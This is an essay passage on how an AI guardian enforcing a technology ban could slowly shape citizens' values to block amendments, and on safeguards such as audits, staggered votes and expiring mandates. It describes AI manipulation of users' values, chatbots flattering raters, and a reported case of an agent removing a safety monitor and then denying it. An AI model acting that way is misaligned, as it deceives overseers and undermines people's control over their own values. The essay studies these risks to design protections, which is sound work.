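Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, designers would have to settle a great deal rigorously in advance, including exactly what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". An amendment channel lets humans modify the guardian while it runs, and founders want one because they can't settle everything in advance. They might do better to look for a nearly unriggable process that is still open to revision, which the researchers leave as an open problem. Fixed voting dates and a rule that only humans may write the ballot question would be a modest start.

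### Whose values should count

Even with honest votes, the founders must decide whether the guardian should try to satisfy voters as they are now or as they will become. Carroll and colleagues study this choice with a simple model in which an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Ordinary Bob gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to seeing conspiracy theories. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives 100 points to seeing more and −100 to being left alone. If the AI then leaves him alone, he returns to his ordinary self.

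Suppose the AI tries to maximise the points that Bob awards over three rounds. Leaving him alone scores 30. Converting him immediately scores −100, then 100, then 100, for a total of 100. Over only two rounds, converting him would score 0 and leaving him alone would score 20, so converting him scores more only if the AI plans far enough ahead.

The researchers say an AI influences people if people's values develop differently than they would have if the AI had always done nothing. The AI does not have to intend this effect. A machine that acted at random would still influence people if its actions happened to change how their values developed.

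The same numbers also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. Once she has exercised, she feels energetic, is glad of the nudge and wants more of them. Many people who object to what happened to Bob would approve of the trainer, but because the numbers are identical, a formula that uses only people's ratings and how the AI changes them must treat Bob and Diana alike. The votes for home searches raise the same difficulty. If support rises after 40 years of schooling, the voters may have learned something or the guardian may have indoctrinated them, and the results alone can't show which.

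Carroll and colleagues compare eight goals that designers might give such an AI, and find a serious flaw in each.

| Goal | Whose values the AI tries to satisfy | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The values people hold at each moment | It pays to change people early and please them afterwards |
| Final reward | The values people hold at the end | Nobody's earlier objections count, so almost any influence can pay |
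| Initial reward | The values people held at the start | The AI may hold people to those values, or make them miserable in serving them |
| Natural shifts reward | The values people would have held at each moment without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on those values, and may still push them elsewhere |
| Constrained real-time reward | The values people hold at each moment, provided the AI leaves their development unchanged | Often the AI may do little or nothing |
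| Myopic reward | Present values, looking one step ahead | The AI is less capable, and some influence pays immediately |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it may still push people away from it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set of values that people could come to hold | Often the AI may do nothing at all |

Developers train chatbots partly on ratings from people who have just read the answers. This is close to final reward, and a chatbot can earn a better rating by flattering the reader or hiding information. Coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal to act on what people would want if they knew more, is a form of privileged reward.

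Founders who fear slow capture may like the initial-reward goal, under which the guardian serves only the founding generation's values. Such a guardian gains nothing by making the founders' grandchildren easier to please. But if Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the AI first learns his values, the AI will keep him one, and will convert him back if he stops believing. Asking him again every few years may not help, because he will still want conspiracy theories.

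Serving people's original values can also change them. In an example the researchers adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition persuades him to become one. He then hates the life, but the AI keeps him in it for the sake of the person he used to be. A guardian devoted to the founders' values could treat their descendants the same way, and would not accept any vote as a reason to stop.

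The myopic goal looks better suited to preventing slow capture, which takes decades. If people vote at 18 and the guardian cares only about the next five years, it has no reason to shape the values of children under 13 to influence their votes, because they won't vote within that time. But such a guardian also wouldn't prepare for a danger ten years away, which is a large part of its job. It could still soothe each year's angry parents if that reduced complaints in the same year, much as a website might use clickbait to get clicks now even if it later loses readers' trust.

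It can also be hard to tell whether a system is short-sighted. Carroll and colleagues show that a video recommender can choose one video at a time and still, after repeated retraining, act as if it were planning the whole evening. This happens if it judges each video by how long the viewer will probably keep watching afterwards. A guardian that acted one year at a time but judged each action by the predicted state of public opinion in 40 years would have the same flaw.

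### A test that may permit only inaction

Unambiguous desirability deserves more attention because it tries to avoid deciding which influence is legitimate. The researchers write θ for a set of values and everything else that affects a person's judgement, such as beliefs and moods. A policy passes if, for every θ that people could reach,

expected value of the policy, judged by θ ≥ expected value of inaction, judged by θ

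The AI may influence people's values only if, whatever they came to value, they would be at least as happy with its policy as with inaction. Among the policies that meet this condition, the AI must choose one that can't be made better by one set of values without becoming worse by another.

The test permits some useful influence. Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that staying stuck would be the worst outcome, so an AI may encourage either career. For Bob, however, the only policy that passes is to leave him alone, because ordinary Bob would object to any conspiracy theories and his objection counts even after he has changed.

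This is attractive for a guardian because the more ways it has of changing people, the more sets of values they could reach, and any one of those sets is enough to block a policy. A very persuasive guardian would therefore need policies that are acceptable even under values it could instil in people but hasn't.

Such a guardian would also have trouble doing its job. Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could apply to a whole society, with θ standing for its combined preferences. In the worked example, a shaper can produce an electorate in which two thirds want the ban lifted, so that electorate is clearly reachable. It would prefer a guardian that did nothing about the technology. The guardian therefore could not enforce the ban today, even though 65% of adults support it, because of an electorate that may never exist. The researchers say that if an AI has no unambiguously good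 actions, people may need to reconsider whether to build it at all, which may be right about a guardian but doesn't explain how to design one.

The test is far too permissive if inaction would be a disaster. Suppose the technology would kill everyone without a guardian to enforce a ban. People with almost any values would rather live under the guardian, even if it also indoctrinated their children. Because the test compares the whole policy with inaction, the indoctrination passes too. The rule for choosing among the policies that pass doesn't help. People would prefer the ban alone if they hadn't been indoctrinated, but might prefer the ban with indoctrination if they had, so neither policy is better by everyone's standards. The founders would have to test the indoctrination separately, by comparing the policy with one that only enforced the ban.

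### What a guardian does when it does nothing

All of this depends on what inaction means. Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI can always do nothing, but admit that inaction can be hard to define in practice. Researchers who study social media have the same trouble choosing a baseline for a platform's recommendations. Some have used a chronological feed, some have used random posts, and others have compared users with people who had left the platform.

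Whether a guardian present everywhere has done anything wrong could depend on what its influence is compared with. Suppose 75% of new voters would want a ban lifted if the guardian had never existed, 70% would if it enforced the ban in silence, and 66% do under the actual guardian, whose schools praise the ban. The guardian has lowered support for lifting the ban by 9 percentage points compared with a world without it. Compared with silent enforcement, the drop is 4 points, which is enough to block the amendment. Compared with carrying on as it did last year, the guardian has changed nothing, because the schools were already open.

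Treating the guardian's conduct last year as inaction would let it keep any influence it had already gained. Comparing its conduct with a world that never had a guardian would blame it for the effects of the ban itself, which the founders chose to impose. Silent enforcement seems the fairest standard, but it isn't neutral. Some children would still decide that the technology wasn't worth having because they couldn't have it. If a child asked the guardian why the technology was forbidden and it refused to answer, the child would learn something from the refusal too.

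Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, so designers should try to govern that influence instead of pretending it isn't there. They want changes in people's values to be coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and endorsed on reflection. Even asking people for their preferences can change their answers. People view a medical treatment more favorably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though both figures describe the same outcomes. So a guardian could change some votes even if all it did was word the ballot.

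Their standards are sensible for a company's assistant, which regulators can inspect and users can stop using. Applied to a guardian, they would require someone to judge whether a whole society's values were developing properly. If the guardian made that judgement itself, standards meant to stop it from shaping people's values would give it permission to do so.

### Influence that nobody intended

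Even if the founders removed every reason for the guardian to change people, it might still hold their values in place by accident. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, models a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant that tries to act on its user's values. The values that would serve people best keep changing as conditions change. Users learn from experience, but the assistant's estimate of their values is always slightly out of date, and its advice draws them back towards that estimate.

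Let V be the user's values, M the assistant's picture of them and E the values that suit current conditions, which the researchers call the environment. Leaving out random exploration and the influence of other people, the model is

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's influence, w is how quickly people learn from the environment and λ is how quickly the assistant learns about its user. Suppose the environment drifts at a steady speed v, and the user and the assistant eventually move at the same speed behind it. The assistant can keep up only if λ(V − M) equals v, so it trails its user by v/λ. It therefore pulls the user backwards with a force of αv/λ. To keep moving at speed v, the user's learning has to supply v and also cancel that pull, so w times the user's lag must equal v + αv/λ. This gives

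lag behind the environment = v × (α + λ)/(λw)

With the default settings of Tomašev and colleagues, α and λ are 0.1 and w is 0.05, so the lag is 40 times the distance the environment moves in one step, compared with 20 times without the assistant's influence. The assistant doubles the lag even though its only goal is to be faithful to its user. Conversation between people doesn't reduce the average lag when everyone faces the same environment, because their pulls on one another cancel out across the population.

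An assistant that learns faster does much less harm. If λ rises to 1, so that the assistant fully updates its picture of users at every step, the lag falls to 22. Under the same equations, the lag rises to 90 if half of what users learn about their environment is filtered through the assistant's outdated picture of them. A guardian that supplied most people's news could therefore slow the change in their values considerably without arguing for anything.

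A guardian's mandate doesn't follow its users around, so the model needs a change to represent one. As an illustration, replace the assistant's picture M with a fixed target T, which could be the attitude towards the ban that the guardian conveys whenever it answers a question. In an environment that stands still, people's values stop changing when the two pulls balance, at

V = (αT + wE)/(α + w)

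At the same settings, this is two thirds of the way from the environment's values to the guardian's. (The fraction is unrelated to the two-thirds majority for an amendment.) An ordinary assistant's pull disappears if the environment stops moving, because its picture of the user catches up with the user, but a guardian with a fixed target keeps pulling forever. If the environment keeps moving, people's values follow at only a third of its speed, so the gap between them and the environment grows without limit.

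Tomašev and colleagues include a milder version of this, in which both a developer's written principles and the user's own values influence the assistant. If the two have equal weight and the other settings stay the same, people's values settle halfway between the principles and the environment. A guardian could therefore have a large effect on its amenders even if their own values also influenced it.

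These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured α for a real assistant, and a step of the model has no fixed length in years. The model's population never changes, so it can describe adults during one generation but not one cohort replacing another. The model also assumes that people ought to adopt the environment's values, whereas the researchers acknowledge that society may drift somewhere harmful, such as towards weaker human rights. In that case, an assistant that slowed people's adoption of the new values could protect them, and a guardian's founders might welcome the lag for this reason.

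The researchers suggest letting the assistant's influence weaken when its user falls far behind the environment. In their simulations of a sudden change, this lets people adapt, especially if the assistant also starts learning faster. But the assistant can do this only if it has information about which values the new conditions call for. A guardian would need information about whether the ban still makes sense, but the amendment channel exists so that people can decide that themselves.

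### The neutral guardian's dilemma

If the founders overcame all these difficulties, they could build a guardian that never influenced anyone's values. It would stay out of schools and media and obey every vote. It would also leave others free to shape the amenders' values.

The patient faction described earlier got its amendment passed after about 58 years by teaching 30% of all children. A neutral guardian would let this happen and then lift the ban. If the faction also supplied most children's AI tutors, it could reach far more than 30% of children, and the guardian would still not intervene.

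The alternative is a guardian that stops factions from capturing the amendment process. It would have to decide which schools, churches and television series were part of a capture and which were ordinary culture. Each time it closed one, it would change what some children grew up believing, so it would be shaping the values of future amenders even if it never taught them anything directly.

A simple numerical rule may not stop the guardian from shaping its amenders. Suppose the guardian lets no organisation teach more than a certain share of the country's children. With a limit of 30%, the faction still succeeds. With a limit of 25%, support among new voters reaches only 66.25%, just short of two thirds, and the ban remains forever. Both limits sound reasonable, and the guardian could defend the lower one on grounds of diversity. Whoever sets the limit may be deciding whether the ban survives,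 so the guardian should not set it.

A better compromise is for people to write rules about methods and for the guardian to enforce them on everyone. The rules might forbid secret funding, threats, and obstacles to families who want to leave a school, with human courts deciding when someone has broken them. The faction could then persuade children only in the open, where its rivals could answer. People who think divided control makes changes in values legitimate could accept the result, but those who judge the change itself might not if the ban covered something lethal.

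Rules about methods don't affect everyone equally either. A ban on secret funding does little harm to a popular church, but it could ruin a movement whose donors fear being identified. If the movement opposes the guardian, its donors may well fear the guardian itself. Enforcing the ban would then weaken the guardian's critics, even if the guardian applied it to everyone in the same way.

The founders have to choose between risking a guardian that leaves factions free to shape its future amenders' values and risking one that manages culture to stop them. Leaving factions alone is usually the safer mistake, because a faction has rivals, may lose interest and needs money that voters can refuse to give it, while a guardian that has started to manage culture has none of these weaknesses. The exception is when a faction is about to lift a ban on a technology that could kill everyone, but a guardian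 devoted to its ban would probably see every faction as that kind of threat.

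## Whether outsiders could detect or prevent slow capture

If founders don't want the guardian to police culture, human auditors will have to notice when someone is shaping young people's values. These auditors might work for a court or a university, and would be outsiders only in that the person doing it doesn't employ them. Under a guardian that rules everyone, they probably went to the same schools as the voters, so their values may have been shaped too.

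### What an auditor could measure

Slow capture is hard to see in national polls because support for lifting the ban rises by less than a percentage point a year. It is much easier to see when support is broken down by year of birth. In year 20 of the worked example, 85% of adults under 38 want the ban lifted, compared with 35% of older adults. Surveying a few dozen people in each group would be enough to detect the gap. If the shaping takes 18 years of childhood to reach full effect, support rises by nearly three points with each birth year, which is still easy to detect.

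But young and old disagree about many things even when no one is shaping their values. If 70% of each cohort would have wanted the ban lifted anyway, the auditor finds a gap of 35 points. Suppose 90% of captured societies have a large gap between generations, and so do 60% of other societies. An auditor who initially put the chance of capture at 50% should raise it to only 60% after finding a large gap.

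Comparing young voters with their elders is misleading when a guardian holds support for lifting the ban to 66% in each new cohort instead of 70%. An auditor sees that the young are far keener than their elders to lift the ban, and would probably conclude that the guardian is losing the argument. By year 60 the gap between young and old is gone, because every living voter grew up under the guardian's influence.

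Comparing districts with different schooling gives much better evidence, as it did when China's provinces adopted new textbooks in different years. Founders could require schools to introduce any new lessons about the mandate first in districts chosen by lottery, and in the other districts five years later. Detecting a rise from 60% to 85% would take about 50 young people in each group, while detecting a fall from 70% to 66% would take about 2,100 in each, which is feasible for a national survey.

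A patient shaper can get around the lottery by moving slowly. Eight revisions that each lowered support by half a point would also bring it from 70% to 66%, and detecting any one of them would take about 130,000 people in each group. Pupils in the districts that wait have also had all the earlier lessons, so the lottery can measure the effect of each revision but not their combined effect. If an AI tutor updates every pupil's lessons at once, auditors have no districts to compare.

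Auditors could instead check whether pupils met the opposing arguments, much as the Strasbourg judges read curricula and the Beutelsbach rules require lessons to reflect the debate outside the classroom. They might list the 20 best arguments about the ban and count how many appear in textbooks and in the tutors' replies. But auditors who went to the guardian's schools wouldn't know to list an argument they had never heard. A sealed archive of what the founders' opponents wrote would help for a few decades, though it would contain nothing about life under the guardian. Counting arguments also doesn't show whether anyone paid attention to them.

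### Reasons and slogans

Auditors could ask voters why they want an amendment. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that the usual ways of recording values lose this information. A ranking can show that someone puts career before relationships, but not whether they do so out of ambition or social pressure. Written answers aren't much better, because people asked for their values often give slogans such as "Family Values", which can stand for a detailed position on child welfare or just show which side they are on.

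To get past slogans, Edelman and colleagues recommend interviews in which an AI presents a hard case and asks what the person would pay attention to when deciding. One case concerns how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. People who might have written "pro-life" or "pro-choice" on a form can end up discussing whether a reply is kind or supportive. An interviewer studying home searches could describe one search in detail and ask what would make it wrong. Some voters would ask what evidence the guardian had, or whether the family could refuse. Others might only be able to repeat that searches keep people safe.

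This would expose crude indoctrination, but a guardian with patient tutors can teach reasons as easily as slogans. Many people also hold sound values they can't defend well. Most would struggle to explain why torture is wrong beyond calling it cruel. If everyone had the same schooling, auditors wouldn't know how well people could have explained their values without it.

The interviewer can also suggest ideas that people then adopt. Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long conversation with an AI, it is hard to separate what people already wanted from what the AI suggested and they accepted. People may be satisfied because the AI understood them or because it manipulated them. The guardian should therefore not conduct the interviews, and neither should any AI that learned about people's values from the guardian.

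### Good arguments produce the same figures

Suppose support among new voters rises from 60% to 85%. This might be because researchers made the technology safe and teachers explained how, or because a faction's tutors stopped mentioning its worst accident. Surveys and many interviews would look the same in both cases, because young people would sincerely say that the technology is safe. The cases differ in whether they are right, which an auditor can investigate. But the auditor would then be judging the amendment on its merits, and wouldn't need to know anything about the voters' childhoods.

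Edelman and colleagues similarly object that data recording only preferences make the turn against slavery look like an arbitrary change of taste. One remedy they discuss is to count a new value as an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in the old one. Auditors could apply this test by asking young voters what their grandparents got wrong, then asking the grandparents whether they agree. If a good argument caused the change, some older people who never attended the shaper's schools should find that argument persuasive.

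I think the most informative interview an auditor could hold is with grandparents who escaped the shaping, to find out whether they have come to share the younger generation's values. If they have, auditors can be somewhat reassured. Many American adults changed their minds about gay rights, for example, which suggests that they found the arguments convincing. Auditors learn little if the grandparents still disagree, because values can also change as younger people replace older ones. The gap between East and West German views on the welfare state has narrowed mainly in this way, and hardly anyone would call that capture. Auditors can't use this test after 60 years, because no grandparents who escaped the shaping are left to interview.

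### Slower votes

Audits work worst when capture has gone furthest, so founders might prefer voting rules that protect people even if no auditor notices the capture. The table shows when the ban would end under several rules, again assuming that 35% of adults want it lifted at the start.

| Rule for ending the ban | Faction wins 85% of each cohort | No shaper, 70% of each cohort in favour | Guardian holds each cohort to 66% |
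|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of all voters | 38 years | 54 years | never |
| Two thirds in two votes, four years apart | 42 years | 58 years | never |
| Two thirds of all voters and a majority in each of three age groups | 46 years | 54 years | never |
| Two thirds in each of three age groups | 53 years | 58 years | never |
| The ban lapses every 30 years unless a majority renews it | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |

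Sweden's parliament must pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between, so voters can remove the members who supported it. The equivalent for a guardian would be two referendums four years apart, which protects against a sudden campaign. Suppose 60% of voters want the ban lifted, and chatbots win over 19 in every 100 opponents just before the first vote, as the most persuasive model did in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Support rises to 67.6% and the amendment passes the first vote. If 40% of that gain lasts until the second vote, support falls to 63% and the amendment fails.

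The faction could run the campaign again, which would raise support to about 70%. A second vote would therefore only delay slow capture, as would the two votes Albert proposed. Legitimate change would also have to wait four years, which is a minor drawback unless the existing rule is doing serious harm. A guardian that wants to keep its ban would welcome the second vote, since the ban survives if either vote fails.

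Requiring a separate majority in each age group is a better defence, because anyone who shapes children's values reaches the oldest voters last. Suppose an amendment needs two thirds of all voters and also a majority in each of three groups: under 38, 38 to 57, and 58 and over. In year 38 the oldest group still consists entirely of original voters, so the faction has to wait until year 46. The rule doesn't delay an amendment that has 70% support in each new cohort without anyone shaping their values, since that amendment needs 54 years to reach two thirds overall anyway.

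The rule gives every age group a veto. If all voters under 58 wanted a change and 49% of the older ones did, the change would fail despite 83% support overall. Raising the requirement to two thirds in each group would delay the faction further, but it would also help the guardian. Suppose 75% of every age group would support a new limit on the guardian that nobody has proposed yet, and the guardian starts shaping new cohorts so that only 66% of them would. The guardian would need about 56 years to make the limit unwinnable if it required two thirds of the whole electorate, but only about 19 years if it required two thirds of every age group, because the guardian would only have to shape the youngest group.

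### Barring the guardian from schools and media

A rule that kept the guardian out of schools and media would stop it from spending 40 years teaching children to approve of home searches. The rule would not stop human factions from shaping future generations' values, because a neutral guardian would leave those factions alone. The guardian would also keep some influence, because it would have to explain what the law forbids and why it arrested someone, and it could choose which accidents to announce.

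The model adapted from Tomašev and colleagues gives a rough idea of how strict the rule would have to be. Suppose ordinary life pulls the share of people who want the ban lifted towards 70% and the guardian pulls it towards zero. With the settings used before, the share stays above two thirds only if the rule removes about 97.5% of the guardian's pull. Nobody has measured the real settings, but a rule that removed most of the guardian's influence could still leave enough to block an amendment.

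The rule could also hinder legitimate change. The guardian would probably know more about the banned technology than anyone else. If it found that the technology had become safe, voters should hear about it. Founders could allow the guardian to answer a legislature's written questions in public, so that its critics could reply.

### Publishing what the guardian tells people

If the guardian must talk to people, it could publish what it tells them. This would stop any shaper that relies on telling different groups incompatible things. Auditors could read a random sample instead of everything. If 1 conversation in 200 broke a rule, a sample of 600 would have a 95% chance of including at least one violation.

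But slow capture may not require any improper conversations. Suppose the guardian mentions the technology's dangers first in 55% of its answers and the benefits first in 45%. Auditors could detect the tilt from about 800 conversations, but they would still have to decide whether it was bias or a fair reflection of the evidence. Publishing the conversations could also discourage the people the safeguard is supposed to help, because it exposes their questions. Someone who wants to organise an amendment may be afraid to ask how, even if the guardian removes names.

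Some AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave, but these reveal less than published conversations would. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, McMullan and Frazier (2026) count only Anthropic and OpenAI as having separate documents that set out a model's values and guide its training. By their definition, xAI, whose Grok is due to tutor El Salvador's pupils, has published only the standing instructions it gives its models.

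Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives a rule of thumb for spotting manipulation. Influence is a red flag if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing it, or expects the person would be upset to discover it. Anthropic wants people's trust in AI to depend on how reliable the AI is. It wants Claude to be even-handed about politics by default, though businesses that build products on Claude can change some defaults. It also wants Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately.

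The rule of thumb would detect a tutor that secretly campaigned for searches. It works less well on a guardian whose former pupils are grateful for their upbringing, because they wouldn't be upset to learn how it had shaped their values.

In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promises not to allow its models to be used for large-scale manipulation, for undermining human autonomy or for "eroding participation in civic processes". In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values, including human agency, which it introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The promises about manipulation and autonomy did not change, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026).

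Mowshowitz also quotes a new passage in which OpenAI writes that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose". The model may point out consequences that people have overlooked, but it must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. A guardian that followed this rule couldn't treat an amendment as passed just because it predicted that people would pass it, but it could still raise children to want the amendment and then wait for them to vote.

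Outsiders can partly check whether OpenAI's models follow its Model Spec. Alongside *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI released test scenarios that cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. The company admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training can teach them things that conflict with it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company made the same admission about the new version in October. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

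Other promises are harder to check. OpenAI promises never to use its standing instructions to make ChatGPT deliberately less objective, but outsiders would need to see those instructions to check this, and the promise covers only the company's own products. A few test scenarios might reveal a biased answer but are unlikely to reveal a slight bias whose effect adds up over a whole childhood.

McMullan and Frazier add that no independent body settles disputes over what such documents mean. They think the US government could probably require companies to publish them, but that dictating the values in them would often violate free speech. As a buyer, the government has more freedom to refuse models that don't meet its specifications. A public school system could presumably do the same by buying AI tutors only from companies that let auditors read the tutors' conversations.

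### Communities schooled apart

Founders could preserve a comparison group by letting some communities educate their own children. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, though state law required attendance until 16. The parents believed high school would endanger their children's salvation and their community's way of life. The justices were impressed by the community's long record of supporting itself and the practical training it gave teenagers at home.

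The burden falls on the children. Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part, objected that his colleagues had weighed the parents' wishes against the state's without finding out what most of the children wanted. A teenager who hoped to become a scientist or a concert pianist might permanently lose the chance. Under a guardian, the founders would accept this loss partly for other people's benefit, because they want these children to show what everyone else might have believed.

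Such a community would provide only limited evidence. The Amish differ from their neighbours in religion, work and family life, so a four-point gap in support for an amendment would mean very little. The guardian enforces its ban in Amish communities too, and some members may stop wanting the technology because they can't have it. Choosing the communities by lottery would make the comparison fairer, but few parents would let a lottery decide whether their child went to high school.

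A small separate community would not prevent capture either. If 5% of children grow up apart and 60% of them support lifting the ban, a faction that wins 85% of the rest succeeds after 39 years instead of 38. About 73% of all children would have to grow up apart to stop the faction.

Founders could use the communities as an alarm and postpone a vote whenever the communities' views differed from everyone else's by 20 points. But this would let community elders veto legitimate changes by raising their own children to disagree. A shaper could also avoid the alarm by winning over only a few villages.

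### Mandates that expire

An expiring mandate is the strongest of these safeguards against a guardian that wants to keep its rules. If 70% of each cohort would otherwise want the ban lifted, the guardian can block an amendment by persuading fewer than 6% of those supporters to change sides. If the ban lapses every 30 years unless a majority renews it, the guardian could still get past the first deadline by holding each cohort just below 65%. To get past the second, in year 60, it would need to have held each cohort below 50%. That means persuading 29% of the supporters, far more than the 8% typical of China's textbooks.

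Like Jefferson's proposal, the same rule helps a faction that wants to end the ban. The faction would know the date decades in advance and could save its money for a campaign in the final month. The rule hardly blocks any legitimate loosening of the mandate, but it is a bad way to treat a technology that might kill everyone, because it could end a ban that 49% of voters still wanted.

It would be better if the guardian's extra powers expired and the ban stayed until someone amended it. For example, if voters allowed home searches, the permission might lapse after ten years unless two thirds voted to renew it. Voters the guardian had raised to like searches would probably renew it the first time. But the guardian would have to keep winning these votes, and its critics would know when to make their case.

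### Judges restored from storage

Finnveden and colleagues asked how an institution run by AI could keep its systems from drifting away from their original goals. One suggestion is to restart a copy of an AI in its original state before any important decision and tell it only what it needs to know to judge the situation. Because the way it is briefed might affect its answer, the institution could restart several copies, brief them differently, let some advise on how to brief the others, and have them all discuss the decision. If a system endorses something that less informed copies of itself strongly reject, that could be a sign of trouble.

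Founders could store AI judges that had learned how people of their generation reasoned, and restart them whenever an amendment passed. This would allow a test that is impossible with voters, who can't be returned to the state they were in before they started school. For the vote on searches, some judges would read only the evidence about searches, and others would also work through 40 years of the guardian's lessons. If only the judges who took the lessons approved of the amendment, the lessons probably persuaded them. If both groups approved, the evidence convinced even judges the guardian had never taught.

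This would give auditors a comparison group even after everyone alive had gone to the same schools, and it would work against capture by factions as well as by the guardian. But it works only if the judges respond to the lessons roughly as children do, which nobody has shown.

A shaper would try to control what the judges read. After 40 years, much of the evidence about searches would come from the guardian, so people it doesn't control should store the judges and write the briefings. A faction could also change the facts, for instance by making the economy depend on products that need the banned technology. Honest judges might then agree that the ban should end.

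Adding judges reduces only random errors. If each judge is wrong one time in five, independently of the others, a panel of nine deciding by majority is wrong about 2% of the time. But if the founders' generation shared a prejudice, all nine judges would probably share it too. Judges who reasoned like most people in 1950 would have resisted same-sex marriage, and perhaps no briefing would have changed their minds. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an extremely cautious institution could prevent drift by stopping any reasoning that might lead to it, but this would end progress in philosophy. A panel with a veto over every amendment could have nearly the same effect.

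For most amendments, the judges should publish their objections and let living voters read them before deciding in a second vote. A veto is easier to defend when an amendment would give the guardian more power. A mistaken veto leaves the guardian with less power than people wanted to give it, but they can propose the amendment again. If the amendment passes and the guardian uses its new power to shape the next generation's values, those voters may never want to take that power back.
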